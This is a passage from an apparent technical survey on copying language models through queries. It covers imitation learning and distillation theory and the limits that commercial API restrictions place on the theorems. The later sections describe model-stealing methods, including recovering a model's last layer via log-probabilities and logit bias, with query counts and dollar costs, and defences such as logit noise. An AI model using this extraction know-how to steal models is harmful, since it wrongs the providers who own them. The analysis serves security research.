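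In a sequence of one vector, x₁, that vector gets all the attention, so the output is x₁ · v, and D such queries reveal v. With two vectors, the softmax depends only on the difference between their scores, which the learner can recover by inverting it. Suppose the first entry of v is 2, and the learner sends the vector (2, 0) followed by (1, 0). The two vectors contribute 4 and 2, so the output is 2 + 2a, where a is the attention on the first vector. If the output is 3.245, then a = 0.6225. The difference between the scores is then ln(0.6225/0.3775) = 0.5, which is the top left entry of W.

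Repeating this for every entry takes D² more queries, or about 17 million for a width of 4,096. In practice W usually has low rank, because the head works in a smaller space of r dimensions. It is then enough to make a number of queries proportional to rD, which is about 500,000 for r = 128. The method also tolerates small errors in the answers if the weights are bounded and the nonzero entries of v are not too small. Under somewhat stronger conditions, a variant works when the learner sees only whether each output is positive, but it recovers only the direction of v.

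Bhattamishra and colleagues extend the result to a one-layer transformer by assuming an algorithm that can learn the feed-forward network after the attention head. The learner sends each sequence twice, the second time with all signs reversed. This leaves the attention weights unchanged, and subtracting the two answers cancels the feed-forward network's nonlinearity.

Compared with the theorem on logit rank, this result recovers exact weights from a modest number of queries, but it applies to a much simpler model and requires more powerful access. The learner can send any vectors, whereas a chatbot's customers can send only tokens, each of which the model converts into a fixed vector that the customers don't see.

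With several heads, queries no longer determine the weights, because if two heads have the same W, moving part of one head's v to the other changes no output. A copier could still try to reproduce the outputs without recovering the weights, as Golowich and colleagues' learner does, but it is an open question whether an efficient method exists for multi-head attention.

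## Interactive expert queries in imitation learning and distillation

Imitation learning trains a learner to act like an expert, such as a human driver or a larger language model. Long before anyone proved that a low-rank model can be stolen, researchers in this field were asking experts what to do in situations that a learner had reached. The learner's policy gives the probability of each action in each state. For a text generator, the state is the prefix, the action is the next token, and the policy is the language model. An expert who can continue from any state is therefore a conditional sampling oracle. Kakade and colleagues point out the same link for models of physical environments, where developers may be able to request a demonstration starting from a particular state.

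### Behaviour cloning and compounding mistakes

Behaviour cloning needs no queries. The learner uses recordings of the expert to fit a policy that predicts the expert's action in each recorded state. Next-token training on a fixed collection of texts is a special case of behaviour cloning. The recordings contain only states that the expert reached, so a learner that makes a mistake may reach a state that no recording covers.

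Suppose the expert picks a first symbol with a fair coin and then repeats it T times. The cloned policy copies the last symbol, but at each step it slips with probability ε and writes the other one. On the expert's own strings, it predicts about εT symbols wrongly. When it writes by itself, a slip makes every later symbol wrong until the next slip. The t-th copied symbol is wrong if the number of slips so far is odd, which has probability

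½ − ½(1 − 2ε)ᵗ ≈ εt for small εt.

Adding this up over all T steps gives about εT²/2 mistakes. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the learner makes 4.7 mistakes on average instead of 0.1. Doubling T to 200 raises the average to 17.7.

In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) cite an example by Kääriäinen with the same formula. They also state the general bound that, if each step costs between 0 and 1 and the learner errs at rate ε in the states the expert visits, the learner's total cost over T steps exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε.

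### DAgger

Ross and colleagues proposed an interactive method called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation".

1. Train a policy on recordings of the expert.
2. Run the current policy and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of these states, and add the answers to the data.
4. Retrain on all the data collected so far and return to step 2.

In the example, a slip can produce the prefix 0001, which the expert continues with 0. This answer contradicts the rule "copy the last symbol", which fits all the original recordings, and supports "copy the first symbol". A learner that copies the first symbol and slips at the same rate makes only εT mistakes, because its slips don't affect later symbols.

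Ross and colleagues prove that DAgger produces at least one policy whose cost exceeds the expert's by at most uTε plus a constant. Here ε is the error of the best available policy on the states collected during training, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right after it. The proof assumes a bounded, strongly convex training loss and a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT.

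The bound is linear in T only if u does not grow with T. In the example, u is 1 because the expert returns to the first symbol immediately. An expert that always copied the last symbol would produce the same recordings but would continue 0001 with more 1s. One slip could then lead to T mistakes, and the bound would be quadratic again.

### Cloning with log loss

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that the quadratic cost is not inherent in learning from recordings. They analyse cloning with log loss, which chooses the policy that makes the recorded actions most probable. Developers train language models with the same loss. Suppose the expert is deterministic and belongs to a finite class Π of candidate policies, and the total reward for a run lies between 0 and R. With n recordings, the learner's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most

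8R · ln(2|Π|/δ) / n

with probability at least 1 − δ. The length T does not appear. For a pass-or-fail task with a million candidate policies and δ = 0.01, about 1,530 recordings bring the shortfall below 0.1, whether each run has 100 steps or 100,000.

The older analysis combined two worst cases that can't occur together. In the first, the recordings guarantee an error rate per step of only about 1/n, because the errors may cluster in a few runs. In the second, a single early error ruins the rest of the run. But if the errors cluster in a fraction 1/n of the runs, only those runs are ruined. If they were spread evenly, the learner would depart from the expert in a fraction of about T/n of the runs, and the difference would have shown up in the recordings. Log loss accounts for this because its sum over a run is the negative logarithm of the probability of the whole run. For example, a learner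 that errs with probability 0.001 at each symbol gives the expert's string of 1,000 symbols a probability of only 0.37.

If each step can earn a reward of up to 1, then R = T and the shortfall is linear in T. Foster and colleagues prove that no interactive algorithm can improve on this in general. Their counterexample has only two states, two actions and two policies, and the expert can recover from any mistake with little loss of reward. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer runs did not noticeably increase the shortfall. The shortfall did grow with length when the task was to close brackets in the right order, apparently because longer strings required a more complex expert.

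The result assumes that the learner uses the same parameters at every position, as transformers do; otherwise ln|Π| can itself grow with T. It also assumes that the class contains the expert and that the expert is deterministic, but language models usually sample their tokens. For stochastic experts, the shortfall can shrink as slowly as 1/√n, and if R = T the learner may need on the order of T² recordings.

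### When interaction still helps

Interaction can spare the learner from imitating complicated behavior. Foster and colleagues construct a two-step task in which the expert's first action follows a complicated random pattern, but the second action can easily correct any first one. A cloner has to learn the pattern, but DAgger can skip it and learn only the correction.

They also describe a task with a special state that reveals which policy the expert follows. The expert never goes there, so recordings of the expert don't include it, and nothing in DAgger leads the learner there either. A learner that deliberately visits the state identifies the policy almost at once. The prefixes with a single 1, which a learner can query to solve noisy parity, play the same role.

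The comparison also depends on whether one counts whole runs or labelled states. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count labelled states. Their version of DAgger asks the expert to label one state per run, and it has a better guarantee than cloning if an interactive label costs much less than R/u times as much as a recorded one. On several simulated robot tasks, it matched or beat cloning with half as many labels.

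The gap is much larger when the expert is unreliable. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) consider an expert that follows a good policy with probability 1 − η at each step and otherwise draws its action from a noise distribution. The learner tries to match the good policy. A recording of T steps is free of noise with probability only (1 − η)ᵀ, and after an error the expert may be in states that the good policy never reaches. Sriraman and colleagues prove that the number of recordings needed can grow exponentially with T. Their upper bound contains the factor (1 − η)^−(T+2), which is about 8 billion for η = 0.2 and T = 100. If the learner instead takes the actions itself and asks the expert for advice at every step, the expert's errors don't affect the next state, and a polynomial number of runs is enough.

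### Savings in computation

The savings described so far are in data, but the obstacle in noisy parity is computation. Cloning with log loss doesn't remove this obstacle, because with 100 random bits the learner would have to find the most probable of 2¹⁰⁰ candidate models.

Querying the learner's own strings does not by itself solve this problem. If the learner writes fair random bits, its prefixes are distributed like those in plain samples, so a prefix with one noisy label is equivalent to another plain sample. The learner gains an advantage by asking about the same prefix repeatedly. With about 50 labels for each of slightly more than 100 random prefixes, it can remove the noise by majority vote and find the secret set by Gaussian elimination.

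Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, study how data and computation each limit a learner whose model class does not contain the expert. They measure error by the squared Hellinger distance, another distance between distributions. With unlimited computation, the learner can keep its error within a constant factor of the error of the best model in its class, plus sampling error. But for any method that minimises a sum of losses over tokens, including the losses used by interactive algorithms, the factor can grow in proportion to T. For simple softmax models with fixed features, they prove under a standard cryptographic assumption that no efficient algorithm can achieve a constant factor.

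In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) give a case where interaction does save computation. Their learner tries to match the expert's expected reward. It uses a class of functions that contains the expert's value function, which gives the expected reward after each possible action. For written reasoning, an earlier method searches all Oᵀ complete answers for the best one. Their algorithm, OVI, improves the policy one token position at a time, which is exponentially faster if it can also solve an optimisation problem over the value functions.

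In their control experiments, the expert's network had 64 neurons per layer. Cloning and DAgger did worse as the learner's network shrank, while OVI did well even with two neurons per layer. Without such knowledge of the value function, expert queries may not help a learner that can't represent the expert. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that in this situation even an expert that returns values can't improve the statistical guarantee.

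OVI does not necessarily copy the expert's distribution. In one synthetic task, its reward approached the expert's while the total variation distance between the distributions of their runs stayed constant. Matching the expert's reward is enough for a copier who wants good performance on a task, but it is weaker than the goal of the copying theorems.

### Distillation as imitation

In distillation, the expert is a teacher model and the learner is a student. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (Di, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two forms by which model writes the text. In off-policy distillation, the teacher writes complete answers and the student trains on them. This is behaviour cloning, and for a given prompt the answers are plain samples from the teacher. In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer and the teacher returns log-probabilities for its tokens.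 The student may make an error that the teacher would almost never make, so the teacher has to evaluate what follows a prefix it might never have produced.

| Method | Source of prefixes | What the teacher returns |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on answers | teacher's text | sampled tokens |
| Off-policy distillation with logits | teacher's text | log-probabilities of all tokens |
| On-policy distillation | student's text | log-probabilities of the student's tokens, or of all tokens |
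| DAgger with a language model | student's text | sampled next tokens |
| Copying low-rank models | prefixes that span the space | many sampled continuations |

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the teacher's score for each token as a dense reward, which makes on-policy distillation a form of reinforcement learning. But a score can contain less information than a sample. Liu and Wei (2026), in *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation*, show that a student can miss the teacher's preferences if it sees the teacher's probabilities only for tokens the student chose. For example, if the teacher almost always picks one token out of 50,000, a student that guesses uniformly has a 1 in 50,000 chance of trying that token, whereas a single sample from the teacher would very likely reveal it.

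Teachers can also give poor guidance on unfamiliar prefixes. Di and colleagues describe experiments in which guidance became less effective as the student's text grew longer, and others in which teachers reinforced repetitive or meaningless continuations.

### Experiments with language models

Sriraman and colleagues tested both kinds of distillation on GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using a Gemma 3 teacher with 1 billion parameters and a Gemma 3 student with 270 million. At temperature 1 the teacher solved 59.89 per cent of the problems, and students trained on-policy did substantially better than students fine-tuned on its answers. At temperature 4 the teacher solved none, and neither did students trained by fine-tuning or standard on-policy distillation. Students trained with one variant of their method, NAIL, did solve some. In this variant the student always writes its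 own most probable token, and training minimises a reverse KL divergence between the student's and the teacher's predictions. A higher temperature flattens the teacher's probabilities without changing their order, so the student can still learn which token the teacher ranks highest.

The theoretical version of NAIL needs only one token sampled from the teacher after each prefix of the student's answer. The variant that succeeded on GSM-8K instead used the teacher's probabilities, which many closed services do not expose, as *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) notes. In a smaller experiment, students were trained to add 31 numbers modulo 7. The teacher had 20 per cent noise per token, and its answers became entirely random after the first error. Both NAIL variants reached perfect accuracy, while fine-tuning and standard on-policy distillation learned nothing from more than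 a million interactions with the teacher. With a noiseless teacher, fine-tuning on its answers learned fastest, as Foster and colleagues' theory would suggest.

In *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation*, Ghita, Desai and Boier (2026) used a method that needs only finished text. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model sorted 500,000 synthetic financial headlines into 35 classes and wrote out its reasoning, producing about 2.6 billion training tokens. The researchers then trained smaller versions of the model on either this text or the teacher's logits. Repeated rounds of pruning and logit-based training reduced the model to 16 per cent of its original size while keeping useful accuracy on the task. Comparisons with students the same size as the teacher showed that training caused about twice as much of the performance loss as compression did. Ghita and colleagues left out on-policy distillation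 partly because generating new student text at every step would have required much more computation.

On-policy training may not always require querying the teacher throughout training. Lightning OPD collects text once from a frozen early version of the student and stores the teacher's log-probabilities for it. *Rethinking Offline On-Policy Distillation* (2026) instead stores a compact summary of the teacher's distribution over tokens. Its method outperformed ordinary on-policy distillation on the benchmarks it reports, although the teacher never evaluated new text during training. This suggests that prefixes resembling the student's own writing can provide much of the benefit of on-policy training without continued teacher queries.

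### Why the copying guarantees do not carry over

DAgger and on-policy distillation query the teacher on prefixes the learner generates. This helps correct the learner's frequent mistakes, but those prefixes may not provide a basis for the teacher's continuation distributions. Liu and Moitra's learner instead searches for prefixes whose continuation distributions approximately form such a basis, which it can do in polynomial time because the rank is low.

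The guarantees for distillation either assume an optimiser can do the required computation or make that computation exponentially large. DAgger assumes a training algorithm can find a good policy at each round. The theoretical version of NAIL keeps a separate weight for every candidate policy, so noisy parity with 100 random bits would need 2¹⁰⁰ weights. Di and colleagues prove that the cumulative divergence between the student and its target grows only logarithmically with the number of training rounds, but their basic algorithm stores separate counts for every prefix. They also extend the statistical result to more general classes of models. None of these results shows that a student trained by gradient descent will come close to its teacher's distribution in polynomial time.

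## Whether commercial APIs supply the oracle the theorems assume

The conditional sampling oracle accepts any prefix and returns a fresh, complete continuation, as often as the learner asks. Commercial services once came close to this, but the documentation that OpenAI and Anthropic published up to late 2026 describes much narrower access. Some restrictions remove something the proofs need. Others leave the proofs intact but change the distribution a copier would learn, or only make copying more expensive.

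### Fixing the start of a reply

Older completion services took plain text and continued it, so the customer chose every token of the prefix. Chat services take a list of messages, each labelled with its author's role, and return a new reply. To learn how the model replies to a user's message u, the learner in the theorems needs samples of the continuation f from p(f | u, h) for any opening h of the reply that it chooses. An ordinary chat request supplies no opening, so it gives samples only from p(f | u).

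Prefilling used to close this gap. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* explains how customers could write the start of Claude's reply and have the model continue it. In one example, the user asks for Claude's favourite colour and the prefilled reply breaks off just after "it would be green because", so the model has to continue with a reason for liking green. If the customer puts the same words in the user's message instead, the model treats them as the user's and may respond with a comment or a question about them. Both requests sample from conditional distributions of the model, but neither distribution determines the other.

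Anthropic has withdrawn prefilling from its newer models. An unofficial guide, *Fix Claude Opus Prefill Not Supported* (2026), reports that Claude Opus 4.6 returns an error for prefilled requests. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) record the same change for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and Anthropic lists it again for Fable 5.2, released in November. The newest Claude models also reject requests that force a tool call, which was another way to fix how a reply starts.

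OpenAI's chat interface lets customers include messages in the assistant's role, but its reference page, *Create chat completion*, describes the result as a response to the conversation, not a continuation of the last message. Customers can also submit the text they expect in the reply, but this only speeds up generation where the model would have written the same tokens anyway.

Suppose a service answers a fixed request with 100 random bits and a label, which is the noisy parity of a secret set of those bits. A copier who can prefill the start of the reply can find the set from 5,200 draws. Without prefilling, every draw starts with new random bits, and no known polynomial-time algorithm can learn the set from such samples. The copier could put chosen bits in the request and ask for the label, but the model might not apply the same rule to them. The theorems' guarantees therefore don't apply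 to replies longer than one token when the copier can't control the prefix. If the reply is a single token, such as "yes" or "no", the user's message is the whole prefix, so prefilling isn't needed.

Customers keep some control at the boundaries between messages, because they can send a whole conversation and sample the next reply many times. With recent Claude models, the conversation includes blocks that stand for the model's hidden reasoning. Fable 5.2 returns an error if the customer has edited anything before such a block, and the blocks work only in the account that produced them or a linked one. Someone copying the model can therefore resample from a prefix the model wrote, but cannot freely change that prefix while keeping the reasoning.

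### Temperature and top-p

The theorems assume that the service draws each token with the model's own probability, which means a temperature of 1 and no excluded tokens. Top-p sampling excludes tokens by keeping only the most probable ones, enough for their total probability to reach a chosen share, and then rescaling their probabilities to sum to 1.

Providers have gradually reduced customers' control over temperature and top-p. According to an Anthropic migration guide, Claude Sonnet 3.7 accepted values for both settings, while Sonnet 4.5 accepted only one of the two. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, also sells access to Claude, and its *Claude Fable 5* gives a fixed temperature of 1 and a top-p of at least 0.99 but below 1. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* allows only a top-p of 0.99. Customers may omit both settings, and Anthropic tells them to do so for Fable 5.2. OpenAI's reference allows temperatures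 from 0 to 2 but warns that support varies between models. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer infers that some GPT-5 models run at a top-p of 0.98 whatever the customer requests, but this behaviour is not documented.

A temperature of 1 matches the theorems' assumption, but a top-p of 0.99 introduces an error that grows with each token. If the service discarded 1 per cent of the probability at every token, a 100-token string from the full model would avoid all the discarded tokens with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 0.37. The total variation distance between the full and truncated distributions over strings would then be 0.63.

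A copier could try to learn the truncated distribution instead, but discarding tokens is not a linear operation, so truncating a low-rank model can produce a high-rank one. Tokens with probability zero also have no finite logit. Price and colleagues' distance estimator does take less work on a truncated distribution, because fewer tokens can come next.

A fixed temperature also prevents an attacker from raising the temperature to estimate the logits from fewer draws. Even OpenAI's maximum of 2 is too low to help much. In the earlier example with 50,000 tokens and logits of up to 10, it reduces the draws needed per prefix from 3 × 10¹⁸ to about 5 × 10¹⁴.

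### Watermarks

When a language model could choose any of several next words, a random number normally determines which one it generates. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that a secret key and the few preceding words now determine Claude's choice instead, so anyone with the key can later estimate whether Claude wrote a text. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, explains that the key and the recent tokens produce a pseudorandom score for each candidate token, and that sampling favours candidates with good scores. The method is a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, and Anthropic adopted it to comply with the European Union's AI Act. Anthropic and other large developers have signed the same code of practice. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists the watermark for all current Claude models, including when customers reach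 them through AWS, Google Cloud or Microsoft.

A simple scheme of this kind changes the probabilities a copier observes. In the two-state HMM of the running example, the probability of a 1 after the prefix 1 is 0.68. Suppose the service draws two candidate symbols from the model and uses the key and the recent symbols to assign each symbol a score of 0 or 1. It outputs the candidate with the higher score, or picks one at random if they tie. If 1 has the higher score after this prefix, its probability rises to 1 − 0.32², or about 0.90. If 0 has the higher score, the probability of a 1 falls to 0.68², or about 0.46. If the scores tie, it stays at 0.68. Averaged over all four ways to assign the scores, the probability is still 0.68, so the watermark favors neither symbol overall.

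But the key stays the same from one request to the next, so every draw after a given prefix has the same bias. A copier that sends one prefix 26,500 times, normally enough to estimate a probability to within 0.01, might get a precise but wrong estimate of 0.90, and more draws would not correct it. The watermark therefore disrupts the repeated sampling after one prefix that the proofs depend on. It has little effect on ordinary distillation, which uses many different prompts, because the biases largely cancel.

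The watermarked service still has a definite distribution, but it is a poor target for copying. If the scores depended on the last four tokens, a vocabulary of 50,000 would give about 6 × 10¹⁸ contexts, each with its own pseudorandom scores. Where only one word fits, as in the answer to a sum, the watermark cannot change the output, so the copier sees the model's own choice.

### Filters and hidden instructions

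Anthropic runs safety classifiers on requests to Fable 5 and on its replies during generation, so a refusal can replace a reply or cut it short. If refusals count as possible outputs, the total variation distance between the filtered and unfiltered replies to a message is the probability that the filter intervenes. The filter changes the distribution only slightly for most everyday messages. But if it blocks every request that contains a particular prefix, the copier gets no samples of the model's continuations of that prefix, and the theorems no longer cover the unfiltered model.

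Hidden instructions are a smaller obstacle to applying the theorems. OpenAI's interface has a separate role for developers' instructions, which the model is meant to follow regardless of what the user writes. Someone who copies an application through its chat window samples from p(f | s, h), where s is the developer's instructions, which they may never see. If s is fixed, the matrix of continuation probabilities contains only those rows of the full model's matrix whose prefixes begin with s. Selecting rows can't raise the rank, so the theorems still apply to the model combined with its instructions. If the developer changes s during the attack, the copier's samples come from more than one distribution.

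### Hidden reasoning

Fable 5.2 adjusts how much it reasons before it answers, and customers can't turn the reasoning off. Anthropic never returns the raw reasoning, only a summary on request, but customers still pay for the reasoning tokens. OpenAI's limit on reply length counts both reasoning and visible tokens, and customers can set the reasoning effort to "none" on some of its models.

Write z for the hidden reasoning and y for the visible reply. The customer sees samples from

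p(y | u) = Σ p(z | u) · p(y | u, z), summed over all possible reasoning z.

The reasoning acts like the hidden states of an HMM. If it has a fixed length, each row of the visible matrix of continuation probabilities is an average of rows of the full matrix, so hiding the reasoning can't raise the probability rank. But hiding it can raise the logit rank enormously, as with the model that labels two 20-bit strings, and then Golowich and colleagues' theorem gives no useful guarantee.

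Even if providers restored prefilling, hidden reasoning could keep the service from returning true conditional samples. Suppose the model picks a random bit in its reasoning and then writes that bit twice in its reply. In the model's own replies, a first bit of 1 is always followed by another 1. If a customer fixed the first bit as 1 and the model then generated new reasoning, that reasoning would pick 0 half the time, and the model might continue with a 0. To return a true conditional sample, the service would have to draw reasoning that fits the chosen opening h. Doing this by trial and error takes about 1/p(h | u) attempts, which is the repeated sampling the oracle is supposed to avoid.

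There is probably no general shortcut. In the earlier example of a one-way function, a model that picks w in its hidden reasoning can easily write g(w) followed by w. But to continue from a given g(w), it must invert g. A model that writes token by token can answer conditional queries efficiently only if the prefix includes everything it has written, including its hidden reasoning.

A service that hides its model's reasoning steps also withholds much of the text that would help someone copy a skill rather than a distribution, though its visible replies may still explain the answers. In Nie and colleagues' experiment with school mathematics, the student that trained on the teacher's text needed only 2,000 step-by-step solutions from the teacher.

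### Independent draws from one model

The proofs use Hoeffding's inequality to set the number of draws, and it requires independent draws from a single distribution. Apart from the watermark, nothing in the documentation suggests that separate requests are linked, and according to OpenAI's reference, customers can request up to 128 replies to one message. An older option, which OpenAI has deprecated, asked the service to repeat the same random choices but never guaranteed identical results.

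The distribution itself is less stable. OpenAI's API reference describes a fingerprint in each response that customers can use to monitor changes to the system behind the model. Price and colleagues found that even the way a server groups requests can shift the probabilities slightly. Larger changes can happen while the model's name stays the same. On 3 November 2026, Anthropic announced that text from Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos 5 carried its watermark. Customers had been using both models for months, so samples from before and after the watermark's rollout come from different processes.

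Liu and Moitra's theorem holds only if the target stays the same during learning, and commercial models are available for a limited time. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 two months after announcing its deprecation. AWS promises to keep Fable 5.1 until at least September 2027, a year after its release. At 1,000 queries a second, a copier could make about 3 × 10¹⁰ queries in that year. In the earlier example with strings of 100 binary symbols, Liu and Moitra's tree needs 265 million draws to label each prefix accurately enough, so those queries would be enough for about 120 prefixes.

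### Prices, terms of use and distillation campaigns

Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. The table applies these prices to some tasks from earlier sections, assuming 100-token prefixes, one-token replies and no charge for reasoning.

| Task | Queries | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Find the secret set in noisy parity with 100 random bits | 5,200 | $4 |
| Estimate one next-token probability to within 0.01 | 26,500 | $22 |
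| Estimate one next-token probability to within 0.0001 | 265 million | $220,000 |
| Meet Golowich and colleagues' bound for rank 100 | 6 × 10⁵⁶ | about 5 × 10⁵³ dollars |

The last row assumes that a logit query costs the same as a sampled token. On Fable 5.1, cached input costs a fortieth of the normal price, which can greatly reduce the bill for sending one prefix many times but makes little difference to a 54-digit figure. High prices do not contradict a theorem that promises only polynomial time, but they do mean that nobody can afford the guarantee at the stated bounds. A specialised method for a simple model, like the one in the first row, can still be very cheap.

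The terms of use set another limit. Anthropic's release notes mention restrictions on reverse engineering and on duplicating the model's outputs, and Fable 5 has a separate refusal category, "reasoning_extraction", for requests that violate them. Since October 2026, companies that resell access have been able to identify their end customers to Anthropic, which can then restrict or ban a single customer without cutting off the reseller. Providers allow some distillation. For example, OpenAI's reference has an option to store replies for use in OpenAI's own distillation product.

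Laboratories have nevertheless reported large-scale unauthorised copying. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report that Microsoft was investigating whether a group linked to the Chinese company DeepSeek had improperly obtained data from OpenAI. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese laboratories, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*).

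Sixteen million queries would be enough to estimate next-token probabilities to within 0.01 after about 600 prefixes. A campaign of that size is poorly suited to running the theorems' algorithms but well suited to distillation, where each reply to a new prompt is a training example. The 2,000 solutions in Nie and colleagues' experiment would cost about $20 at Fable 5.2's output price if each took 250 tokens. These campaigns are evidence that copying skills through an API is practical, but they don't show that anyone can reproduce a commercial model's distribution.

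### Log-probabilities and the theft of a last layer

Services that return log-probabilities offer part of the logit oracle that Golowich and colleagues' theorem requires. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used only a small part of that oracle to recover the last layer of commercial models. This layer is the matrix W that turns an internal vector of D numbers into one logit per token.

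Every logit vector therefore lies in a space of D dimensions. An attacker can find D, the model's width, by collecting more than D logit vectors from different prompts and computing the singular values of the resulting matrix, which drop sharply after the D-th. The same decomposition gives W up to an unknown D × D linear transformation.

OpenAI's service returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it let customers add a bias to the logits of tokens they chose. A large bias lifts an unlikely token into the top five, where the attacker can compare it with a reference token. Suppose the service returns −0.5 for a token with a bias of 20 and −2 for the reference token. The biased logit is 1.5 above the reference token's, so the original logit was 18.5 below it. Each query reveals four logits this way. For a model with a width of 1,024 and a vocabulary of about 50,000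 tokens, the attack takes roughly 13 million queries.

Carlini and colleagues attacked five models with OpenAI's permission, and OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
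| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

This attack steals much less than the algorithms in the copying theorems do. The last layer can't generate text without the internal vectors, which the rest of the network computes, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to a second layer. But the attack recovers actual parameters of a commercial transformer for little money, which none of those algorithms does.

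OpenAI and Google changed their services after Carlini and colleagues disclosed the attack. OpenAI had already stopped returning log-probabilities for prompt tokens, which an attacker could have used to collect information about many prefixes in one query. Removing log-probabilities while keeping the logit bias would not have prevented the attack, because an attacker can raise a token's bias until that token becomes the most likely one, then calculate its logit from the bias required. The best version of this method needed 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 when log-probabilities were available.

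OpenAI's reference still lists both log-probabilities and biases, with the same warning that support varies. In the forum thread, developers report receiving an error that reasoning models don't support log-probabilities. Several did get log-probabilities from GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 with reasoning switched off, but requests for more than one alternative token often failed.

### What restricted outputs still reveal

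A service that reveals only the K most likely tokens can hide more by returning logits without the constant that turns them into probabilities. The copier then doesn't know the total probability of the hidden tokens. For Nie and colleagues' mathematics model at K = 20, two distributions that fit the same answer can then differ by an average of 0.908 in total variation distance, compared with 0.176 when the service returns probabilities. At K = 100, the average is still 0.809 without the constant.

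These figures treat each answer separately, but the answers are related. A copier who already knew the last layer could normally work out all the logits from D visible ones, because the whole vector depends on only D numbers. With K = 20 and D in the thousands, one answer reveals far too few logits for this. The theorem on logit rank, as stated, therefore doesn't apply to top-K access, but no one has proved that a cleverer learner couldn't succeed by combining many such answers.

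It also protects skills unevenly. Top-K values transferred little of the teacher's skill in mathematics. But when Nie and colleagues repeated the experiment with a teacher fine-tuned to write short programs, a student trained on top-K values recovered 46 per cent of the teacher's gain, and one trained on full logits recovered 44 per cent. A student trained on the teacher's own programs matched the teacher.

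A stricter service might reveal only the order of the tokens, from most to least likely. In *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*, Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) show that an attacker can still approximate the last layer from complete rankings. They treat each token's position in the ranking as a number and apply the same decomposition as Carlini and colleagues. This works because tokens whose logits rise and fall together also move up and down the rankings together. The proof assumes that the internal vectors follow a normal distribution, which is only roughly true, but the method worked fairly well on real text with a 70-million-parameter Pythia model.

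One defence that Carlini and colleagues proposed is to replace the logit bias with a list of tokens that the customer can ban. This defence looks weaker because, as Finlayson and colleagues point out, the list exposes the tokens' ranking. Each time the customer bans the most likely token, the next most likely takes its place.

Rankings also identify a model, because a last layer with fewer dimensions than tokens can produce only some orderings. For a random matrix with seven tokens and three dimensions, Finlayson and colleagues counted 352 of the 5,040 possible rankings. With a real vocabulary, the share is so small that another model almost certainly can't produce a given ranking. After a single training step that changed no weight by more than 0.00013, a Pythia model could no longer produce any of the 100 complete rankings they tested. They also prove that constructing a last layer to fit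 a given set of rankings is NP-hard. For this model, a service that showed between about 370 and 16,000 top tokens would reveal enough to identify the model but too little to recover the layer. Rankings can expose someone who has stolen the weights, but not someone who has reproduced only the behaviour, because that copy has a different last layer.

A provider can also add noise to the logits, which Boyle and colleagues tested on Mistral-7B as a defence against finding the width. Fresh random noise fails because an attacker can average it away, which took about 40 repetitions in their experiments. Adding the same noise to every answer also fails because it barely changes the rank of the table. They therefore generate the noise with a pseudorandom function of the model's internal vector and a secret key, so that the same prompt always gets the same noise and different prompts get unrelated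 noise.

Boyle and colleagues recommend a version in which the service first passes the logits through a curve that flattens low values, then adds the noise. None of the attacks they tried recovered the width, and accuracy on a standard knowledge test fell only from 57.8 to 56.6 per cent. But that test mostly depends on which answer ranks first. The average total variation distance between the original and altered next-token distributions was 0.50, so text sampled at temperature 1 could be very different. They generated the text for their other quality test at temperature 0.1, which hides most of this change.

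Such noise changes the model a copier is trying to learn and probably destroys its low logit rank. One of the tested versions adds normally distributed noise to a quarter of the logits, which moves a logit by about 0.2 on average. In the earlier example, Golowich and colleagues' theorem required an average error below about 10⁻¹⁰⁹.

### Copying only the served behaviour

Someone copying a service may want to reproduce what customers get, not the model behind it. Most of the objections about altered samples then no longer apply, because truncation, watermarks, filters and system instructions are part of the target rather than errors in the samples. Hidden reasoning isn't a problem either, since the customer never sees it.

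It doesn't restore control over the prefix, because the copier still gets only complete replies to each message. It also doesn't make the served distribution low-rank, since the service may still repeat any passage on request.

The theorems' measure of error also gives little weight to messages that the model would rarely write itself, so the copier has to decide which messages matter and collect replies to those. Distillation works this way, and it can succeed without the theorems' guarantees. Services with one-token answers, such as a classifier that accepts or rejects a text, come closer to the oracle the theorems assume. If the service shows its reasoning or doesn't reason at all, and adds no watermark, each request gives a true conditional sample after a prefix that the copier chose.

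### Open-weight and self-hosted models

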